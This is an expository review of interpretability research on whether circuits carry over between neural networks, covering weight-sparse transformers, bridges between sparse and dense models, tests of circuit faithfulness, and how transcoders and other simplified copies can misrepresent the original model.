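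A head's score was the number of selected connections that passed through it, and many heads had equal scores. The usual rule broke ties by head number. Suppose the same 200 heads tie for all ten places on each network's list. If the rule takes the ten lowest-numbered heads, the lists are identical and the overlap is 1. If it instead draws ten at random for each network, the lists share 0.5 heads on average and the overlap is about 0.03. The networks are the same in both cases, so the high score came largely from the arbitrary numbering of heads.

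An ordinary statistical check would have missed this. The overlap of 0.666 looked highly significant because Sheng and Fu's random lists, drawn from the heads that had appeared in the top tens, gave an expected overlap of about 0.20. They also ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time and ranked them by the effect on the network's loss. The top tens from this ranking overlapped by 0.006, roughly what chance would give. But this low overlap doesn't prove that the networks use different mechanisms, because heads with different numbers could do the same job in different networks.

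The score a network gets when compared with itself is also a useful reference. Two extractions from the same network gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections. In the sparse network, random lists of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77, so even an overlap of 0.8 would be weak evidence there. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies report the extraction method, the level of comparison, the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline.

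At a coarser level, the two networks looked alike. In one proof that Sheng and Fu laid out in detail, both networks read information at an early stage, used attention to select what was relevant, and wrote the result back at a later stage. They used different components for these steps, so in this example they share a mechanism only in its general outline. This conclusion assumes that the extracted circuits are faithful, which pruning does not guarantee.

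### What each claim requires

Some disagreements about whether two networks have the same mechanism arise when evidence for one kind of claim is used to support another. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From weakest to strongest, observational claims describe what occurs together, interventional claims describe what changes when something else is changed, and counterfactual claims describe what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not establish a stronger one.

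| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The network's activity contains information about the preceding token | Observation: a simple classifier can extract it |
| Changing the head's output changes how well the network completes repeated text | Intervention: ablate or replace the output on a range of texts |
| On this text, the network would have failed without the head | Counterfactual: the same text without the head, with an account of what else stays fixed |
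| This is the only mechanism for the task | All of this, plus evidence against every alternative of a defined kind |

What stays fixed in an experiment matters because later heads may compensate when an earlier one is missing. An experimenter can rerun the network on the same text, but has to decide whether to let the later heads compensate. The hardest claim to establish is that a mechanism is the only one, as the many circuits in GPT-2 show. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of words such as "encodes" or "the circuit".

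A claim that two networks share a mechanism needs causal evidence from both. If researchers ablate a head in the surrogate but only record attention in the target, they have shown that the head has a causal role in the surrogate and that something in the target has a similar attention pattern.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how closely the networks' internal activity matches, allowing for linear transformations. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network's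 variants, the method counts the two networks as equivalent.

They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The method distinguished all six and also detected partial similarity. Pairs of sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of completing "John gave a drink to", the method classified Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters as equivalent and mostly separated Pythia from GPT-2. The equivalence across Pythia sizes agrees with earlier work by Tigges and colleagues, who tracked circuits across those models.

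Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could then interpret the small model and apply the result to the large one. For now, this faces a version of the extrapolator's circle, because researchers need to know which components of the large model are outside its circuit to make the variants. Whether two networks have the same mechanism also depends on the level of abstraction researchers choose. Sun and Toneva argue that defining sameness without specifying a level would lead to absurd results.

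### The price of a coarse description

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured what researchers gain and lose by changing the level of description. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five language models with roughly two to four billion parameters. They built each circuit once from whole attention heads and MLP layers, and once from individual MLP neurons, of which each model had hundreds of thousands.

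| | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits were stable from one example to the next but barely specific to a task, since ablating the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks but changed with almost every example. Li and Subramani tried learned features as a level between the two in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

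They compared examples and tasks within each model rather than comparing different models, but a similar trade-off applies to transfer between models. A finding about repeated text can take any of these forms.

| Description | Where it could hold | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The network completes repeated text | Almost any capable language model | Its answers, but not the effect of any ablation |
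| Attention brings back information from the earlier occurrence | Most transformers | Blocking attention to the earlier occurrence stops the completion |
| An early head identifies each token's predecessor, and a later head uses this to find the match | Transformers with at least two layers | Ablating the early head disrupts the later one |
| Two particular numbered heads do this | One trained network | Exactly which heads to ablate |

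Each description in the table gives a more useful prediction than the one above it but applies to fewer networks. The two-head description is reasonable to carry over to a frontier model because it leaves out the layer numbers, which varied in Trott's study, but still gives a prediction that an experiment could refute. Suppose the early head's function is spread over 20 heads in the frontier model, and ablating any one of them has no effect. Researchers could keep the claim of a shared mechanism by changing "an early head" to "some early heads". The new description would fit both networks, but it would no longer predict the effect of ablating a single head.

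## Do weight-sparse transformers show how dense ones work?

Circuits in a dense network are hard to trace because almost every neuron takes input from every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the vector at each token position). In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse transformers instead and found some circuits small enough to draw in full.

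Gao and colleagues were partly motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections per neuron, squeezed into a smaller space. Training a sparse network might then show the same computation in an untangled form, or it might produce a different computation that happens to be easier to read.

### How to train a network with few connections

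The networks resemble GPT-2 in design. Gao and colleagues trained them to predict the next token in Python code, as follows.

1. They start with a dense network and make an ordinary training update to all its weights.
2. In each weight matrix, they keep the largest weights, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
3. They repeat this after every update, and usually lower the share of weights they keep over the first half of training. The sparsest networks end up with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

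A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough, so training can still change which connections exist.

These networks are unusual in other ways besides their sparse weights. Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. They add a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. Other language models wrote the training text, and some of it is deliberately simple and repetitive. These choices could also affect which circuits form.

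### How to find a circuit in it

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network must predict which of two tokens comes next. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they attach a switch to every node. A node is a single neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its activity at its average over the training text (mean ablation). An optimiser then adjusts the switches, but not the network's weights, to get a low loss on the task with as few nodes as possible. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's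 edges.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The circuit works in two steps:

- Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
- A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. This raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

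The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are confident that the network closes strings this way on their task.

Another circuit determines whether the network ends a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested in another. Several channels detect opening brackets. One attention head attends evenly to the text, so it averages their signal. A second head activates only when this average is above a threshold, and it makes the network write two brackets.

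The description has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it is less complete than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues removed some apparently redundant components by hand and strengthened two nodes to compensate. The six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217.

Even so, the description predicts specific mistakes. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, while one gives 0.05. But two among 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the network should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse network failed on long nested lists, and that its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

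### Smaller circuits at a high price

On average across the tasks, the sparse network's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense network with the same loss on the training text. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Making a network sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

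Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but think even specialised hardware could not close it. They therefore rule out training a frontier model this way. This means sparse networks can help explain frontier models only if some of the findings also hold for dense networks.

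Gao and colleagues suggest training a series of sparse networks up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. They think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers of every scale learn the same circuit motifs, or recurring patterns. If so, researchers could use the motifs in sparse networks to learn what to look for in frontier models. Their paper contains only preliminary evidence for this hypothesis.

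### What the dense networks did

The most interesting evidence comes from the long lists. Gao and colleagues predicted the failure from the sparse circuit, then gave similar lists to dense networks of comparable ability, which also failed, so the failure is not specific to sparse training. Because the prediction was surprising, its success is better evidence of a shared mechanism than agreement on easy examples would be.

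But the dense networks could fail in the same way for another reason. Because attention weights add up to one, any head that spreads its attention widely gives each token less weight as the text grows. A dense network might combine several such heads, or track brackets with different features, and still fail on long lists. To test for the same mechanism, researchers could look for an averaged bracket signal in the dense network, check that it weakens as the list grows, and strengthen it to see whether the right answer returns.

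Gao and colleagues also compared the sparse and dense networks' losses on individual tokens. Tokens that were hard for the sparse network were mostly hard for the dense one, and the correlation was about as strong as that between two dense networks trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence about circuits, because some tokens, such as the first letters of an arbitrary variable name, are hard for any network to predict.

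### Building a bridge to a dense network

Neither comparison involves the dense network's internals. To connect the sparse and dense networks more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a new sparse network alongside an existing dense one with the same number of layers. They placed a bridge before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense network's activity into the sparse network's and a decoder that does the reverse.

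The dense network stays fixed while training adjusts the sparse network and the bridges. Besides predicting the next token, they have to meet three requirements:

- **Translation:** each encoder and decoder should reproduce the other network's actual activity at that point.
- **Dense to sparse:** if the dense network processes the text up to a bridge and the sparse network does the rest, the final predictions should match those of the dense network alone.
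- **Sparse to dense:** the same should hold if the sparse network goes first.

This is a stricter test than matching outputs, because the two networks have to be interchangeable at every bridge. But the training uses only combinations that switch once between sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer transformer has eight blocks, each of which can be sparse or dense, so there are 256 possible combinations.

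Gao and colleagues used the bridges to transfer an edit from a sparse network to a four-layer dense one. They gave both networks a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse network, they chose a channel that encoded the type of mark and calculated how its activity would differ if the mark were single. They then used the bridge to convert that difference into a change in the dense network's activity, and applied it. The dense network's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

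The other experiment used code ending in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line, whereas `while True` should be followed by a colon. Gao and colleagues edited a channel that identifies lines needing a colon. This made the dense network more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

These experiments provide causal evidence that the dense network's activity at the edited point has a direction that affects which quotation mark it writes. The sparse network helped researchers find that direction. But the experiments don't show how the dense network identifies the type of mark or moves that information to the end of the string. The same edit might work whether the network uses one attention head or twenty.

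A sparse network trained with bridges is also a simplified copy, because it is trained to match a particular dense network. Its circuit for quotation marks resembled the one in the independently trained sparse network, which suggests that sparse training repeatedly produces this solution. But both networks had to use few connections, so the resemblance doesn't show that a dense network would learn the same solution on its own.

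A more demanding test would be to edit the neuron that detects quotations instead of the one that records their type. In the sparse network, weakening the detector should stop the later attention head from finding the opening mark. If the translated edit disrupted attention in the dense network in the same way, this would be evidence that the dense network also connects the two steps, not just that it stores a piece of information.

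### Are the sparse circuits real?

A finding can carry over to dense networks only if it is true of the sparse one. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer transformers trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

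Drori then tested whether the search could find a circuit for a nonsensical task. The ordinary task was to complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. In the altered version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task was easier, needing only about 10 nodes, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough that a researcher could mistake it for a real discovery.

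Some nodes also changed their role when the search switched off the others. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full network. In another circuit, a head attended evenly to the text, although in the full network it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes carried almost no information from other words. A researcher who looked only at the circuit would miss how the full network finds the name.

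The clearest failure came from prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts that named one man and one woman. On these, a circuit can get the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

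One cause may be that a transformer rescales the residual stream vector before passing it to each component. Switching off most of the nodes makes the vector shorter, so rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a node that barely matters in the full network can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the amount of rescaling at the full network's values, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, they also behaved more like the full network in one network but less like it in a smaller one, so rescaling is not the whole explanation.

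A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, described a more general cause in a reply to Drori. If a search can remove any set of components, it can choose ones whose effects cancel out conveniently. Suppose two components push the answer towards "him" and "her" with equal strength. Removing only the second makes the network say "him", although the full network has no preference. The researcher recommends ablating random selections of the unwanted components, or letting an adversary choose the selection that most damages the circuit. A circuit that depends on a convenient cancellation should fail when the adversary restores one of the components. The adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

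Similar problems occur in dense networks. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their full models, and two of the circuits failed. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor details of the ablation can greatly change faithfulness scores.

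Drori's results show that a small circuit with a low loss can misrepresent the network it came from. This weakens the 16-fold comparison, which depends on an automatic search that rewards only small size and low loss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They tried a stricter one, in which a supposedly irrelevant node's activity can be replaced with any activity it shows on other text, and found it much harder to pass.

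Drori's results do not refute every circuit in the original paper, or the case for sparse training. Drori set unwanted nodes to zero instead of to their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also tested their hand-interpreted circuits in other ways, and the bracket circuit predicted the full network's errors on unusual inputs, where many of Drori's circuits went wrong. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and that researchers should check whether sparse networks still have smaller circuits when a more faithful method is used.

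### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid the problem is to study weights without searching for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time and recorded where the network's predictions changed in a large body of text. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

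To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, and if keeping the weight only where the rule did *not* apply undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half the text. They tested the rules on new text, first on one sample and then, more strictly, on ten.

| Network | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
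|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two networks, which learned from the same stories. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four networks. One neuron in the Python network responds to numbers, and the rules for its input weights showed that some weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

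These results support the claim that sparse weights are easier to understand, and they don't depend on the search that Drori criticised. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The results also limit what can carry over to dense networks. If almost no individual weight in a dense network has a simple role, a rule about a sparse network's weight has no obvious counterpart there, and researchers would have to carry over something coarser, such as "one component finds the opening mark and another copies its type". Sheng and Fu compared a sparse and a dense network on simple proofs and also found a similarity only at about this level.

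### Does removing weights uncover a simpler computation?

If a dense network contains simple circuits obscured by unimportant weights, deleting those weights might expose the circuits. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* by removing 70% or 90% of the weights from transformers that classify images, then retraining the networks to recover some of the lost accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the network's decisions about that class.

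Zhang designed the search to avoid the problems Drori found. Each circuit had to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Zhang also prevented rescaling from amplifying the remaining nodes and compared only circuits that matched their networks equally well.

On average, a circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original network and 15.6% to 15.9% in the networks with fewer weights. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but decisions depended on just as many nodes. With 90% of the weights removed, circuits had about one ninth as many weights as the original ones, but only because the whole network had fewer weights.

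The 16-fold figure calls for caution because it counts edges. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 connections between them, while a network that keeps a tenth of its weights has about 10. The sparse network is easier to trace, but it has the same number of nodes to explain. Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse networks, so fewer connections per node may not explain the whole difference. However, Drori's counts came from the less reliable search.

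Zhang's result does not contradict Gao and colleagues, because deleting weights after training differs from keeping a network sparse while it learns. Zhang proposes that sparse training can organise the computation around the few available connections, whereas later deletion removes parts of a computation that has already formed. If this is right, sparse training may create simple circuits that the dense network never had. The evidence is limited because it comes from image classifiers and because deleting weights leaves the original neurons in place. If each of those neurons stores several features in superposition, removing some of their connections may not separate the features.

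### Starting from the dense network

Drori also trained networks with bridges but didn't use them in the analysis. Bridges require researchers to train a sparse network for each dense one they want to study. Some later methods instead impose sparsity on the dense network itself.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparse matrices:

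W ≈ AB

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a new unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Unlike deletion, this creates units that may separate functions mixed together in the original neurons. Yan and colleagues choose *A* and *B* so that their product gives nearly the same output as *W* on the network's typical activity.

At nearly equal loss, the method usually gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders did, and it used less than 1% as much data. It worked for one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, but they then had to adjust the remaining values to limit the accumulated error. These circuits still come from ranking units and fixing the rest at their averages, so researchers should also test them on unusual inputs.

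In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continue training an existing model while penalising connections between tokens. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this left only 0.44% of attention connections active, with a small increase in loss. Circuits in the sparser models needed up to four times fewer attention heads. But the extra training can change how a network reaches its answers. In a toy network that adds two-digit numbers, the dense and sparse versions both gave the right sum, but the dense version spread information across all the tokens while the sparse version used only a few connections.

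Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* applies the adversarial approach to a small dense language model, splitting its weights into parts, only a few of which should matter for any given input. A method like this, or like Yan and colleagues', could test without a bridge whether sparse and dense networks share motifs. Researchers could decompose a dense network that closes quotation marks correctly and look for one part that detects the opening mark and another that encodes its type. They would then have to ablate each part in the original network, on strings not used in the search.

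## When does a simplified copy mislead about the original network?

A simplified copy is easier to read than the original network, but it may work differently even if the two nearly always give the same answers. Researchers fit the copy to the network they want to understand, which seems to give it an advantage over a surrogate trained from scratch. They can measure agreement by running both on the same text and counting how often their answers match.

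*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) relies on an inference like this. It uses copies to compare circuits in models of four sizes, and finds that the smallest lacks one kind of circuit. The copy of that model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, and the paper takes this to rule out a poor copy as the explanation. But the figure measures only whether their answers matched on a particular set of prompts. Two networks can give all the same answers and still compute them differently, as the two XOR circuits showed. The copy's answers may also differ from the original's on other prompts.

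### Copies that fail on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman and colleagues tested for the second problem. They trained small transformers, simplified parts of them, and compared each simplified copy with its original on kinds of input absent from the training data.

The main task was to predict closing brackets in balanced strings, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer learned this from 200,000 strings. The first head seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was. The second used the depth to find the opening bracket that needed closing.

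A head decides where to attend by comparing a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each available position, called a key. In this network, both had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions:** they found the directions in which the keys and queries varied most, and discarded the rest.
- **Clusters:** they sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
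- **All-or-nothing attention:** they made the head give all its attention to the highest-scoring token.

They fitted the first two simplifications to 1,000 training strings. The third needs no data.

A copy with only four dimensions matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions diverged considerably. Both did worse on deeper nesting, where the original chose the correct bracket about 75% of the time and a copy with eight dimensions failed on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The copies kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but blurred the exact depth. Someone who studied only the copies would have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar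 patterns and deeper nesting.

The copy with all-or-nothing attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. In some of its mistakes, the original had given the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over other tokens. The copy attended only to the highest-scoring token, so it didn't have this weakness. Matching the original on unfamiliar patterns therefore didn't guarantee that the copy would match it on deeper nesting.

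Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on code. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time by reducing its dimensions. The simplified copies agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

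The largest gaps were for closing brackets and names that appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in another language. This head behaved like an induction head, so a researcher relying on the copy would have underestimated how well the induction mechanism carries over to new languages.

The experiments used small models and simplified only one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps between the copy and the original. Fitting the copy to more varied data might reduce these gaps, but researchers can't include kinds of input they haven't thought of. Even if the data contain every relevant feature, the copy may not keep them all.

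### Why a copy can lose features that matter

Dimensionality reduction keeps the directions in which a network's activity varies most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that this variance is a poor guide to what a network needs. They trained a small network to produce two outputs from 32 binary inputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four others was odd.

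The network learned to get both outputs right on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the easy output was still perfect, but the hard one was no better than chance. The hard output stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

A simplified copy can fit a layer's activity closely and still omit a feature the original network uses. Suppose the easy feature moves the layer's activity 3 units either way along one direction, and the hard feature moves it 1 unit either way along a perpendicular one. The variances are then 9 and 1. A copy that keeps only the first direction reproduces 90% of the variance but loses all the information needed for the hard output.

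Training the network on the hard output first narrowed the gap in variance, and features that were rare in the training data took up less variance than common ones. The bias towards easy features was widespread, but in one experiment, image classifiers of a common design gave more variance to shape than to colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias simply by assuming that a copy has lost the most complex features.

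Lampinen and colleagues suggest this could explain the results on brackets, if processing unfamiliar strings depends on subtler features. They expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because training them to minimise squared error favours reproducing features with high variance. Transcoders are also trained to minimise squared error, so the concern extends to the copies researchers now use for large models.

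### Replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built copies of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which has its own set of features at each layer. A feature takes its input from the residual stream at its layer and becomes active if that input is above a threshold. It can then contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

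ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), for every layer k up to ℓ

Here a(k) is the activity of the features at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) contains what each of them contributes to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared error of the estimates and penalizes active features. The replacement model uses these estimates in place of all the MLPs.

The largest copy of the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use the original's attention patterns and correct the transcoder's errors. The corrected copy matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two share a mechanism, because the corrections would produce it however inaccurate the transcoder was.

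Ameisen and colleagues tested the simplified copy by ablating features one at a time and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence predicted by the copy had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also disturbed the copy and the original in the same way. The resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. The copy is therefore less reliable for long chains of effects than for short ones.

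The simplified copy also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it leaves out how they form, which matters for repeated text. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The copy shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, so it can't show whether a previous-token head helped the model find the name.

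### How a copy can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter, but they can also leave out an intermediate step that the original network performs. On one prompt, the average path from input to answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, whose features contribute only to their own layer. Much of this reduction comes from features that persist through several layers, which a cross-layer transcoder needs to represent only once.

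Lange and colleagues demonstrate this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) and in a forum post of the same name. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. If ReLU(z) means z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the first layer computes four values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1); f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

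g = ReLU(c − d − 1); h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The sum e + f is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer combines these results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs but used no second-layer features. It learned eight first-layer features that worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The copy turned a two-step computation into two parallel one-step computations. A per-layer transcoder can't take this shortcut, and it learned the original network's second step.

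The difference matters when using the copy to predict the effects of interventions. In the first row of the table, erasing the result of a XOR b changes the original's answer from 1 to 0. The copy would still answer 1, because it computes the answer directly from a, b, c and d. Similarly, a simplified copy of a language model could make an answer that depends on several steps of reasoning look like simple recall.

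Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the penalty for active features. It mainly penalizes a feature for being active and adds little for each further layer the feature writes to, because it depends on the overall length of everything the feature writes. The penalty for a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers is roughly twice the penalty for writing to one, whereas four separate features would be penalized four times as much. Lange and colleagues propose penalizing each layer separately but have not tested this. A reader who tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

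This criticism of simplified copies itself rests on a toy network, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs. The transcoder had 32 features per layer for only 16 possible input combinations, which left room for a lookup table. A complete table for 30 binary inputs would have more than a billion rows, which might force a copy to keep the intermediate steps. The argument that the penalty rewards shortcuts applies to any cross-layer transcoder trained this way, but it does not establish how many shortcuts a copy of a language model takes.

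### Evidence from language models

In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, nearly all the contributions to the cross-layer copy's answers came from the first two layers. Shortcuts would produce these patterns, but so could a faithful copy if many features start early and persist.

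One specific example is how the Gemma model produces the word "sell" in a standard software licence. Per-layer transcoders for the model had features that responded to lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 prompts without them. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead, and in an invented licence it made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely. The cross-layer copy had no matching features and suggested that the model was simply reciting the text.

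The intervention is good evidence that the original network uses some general information about verb forms here. It doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from memory, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be right. One reader objected that the example shows only that one copy missed one feature. The researchers replied that the training penalty encourages such omissions and that they were working on more cases.

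Per-layer transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original network lacks, so agreement with one would not settle the matter either. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) fitted a transcoder to a network that outputs the absolute value of each input separately. One example, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, was repeated to make up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole example, although the original network processed it like any other. It did so because using one feature instead of three reduced the sparsity penalty.

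The two mechanisms agree on the repeated example but respond differently to small changes. If the first input falls slightly, only the first output changes in the original, but the memorised feature changes all three. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the memorised feature disappeared. Olah stresses that these results are preliminary, and doesn't expect a perfect match in real models because superposition would blur their Jacobians.

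In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 per-layer transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Some features closely matched individual neurons in the original, and in later layers these features often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. In one layer of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that matched neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while the rest scored about 0.05.

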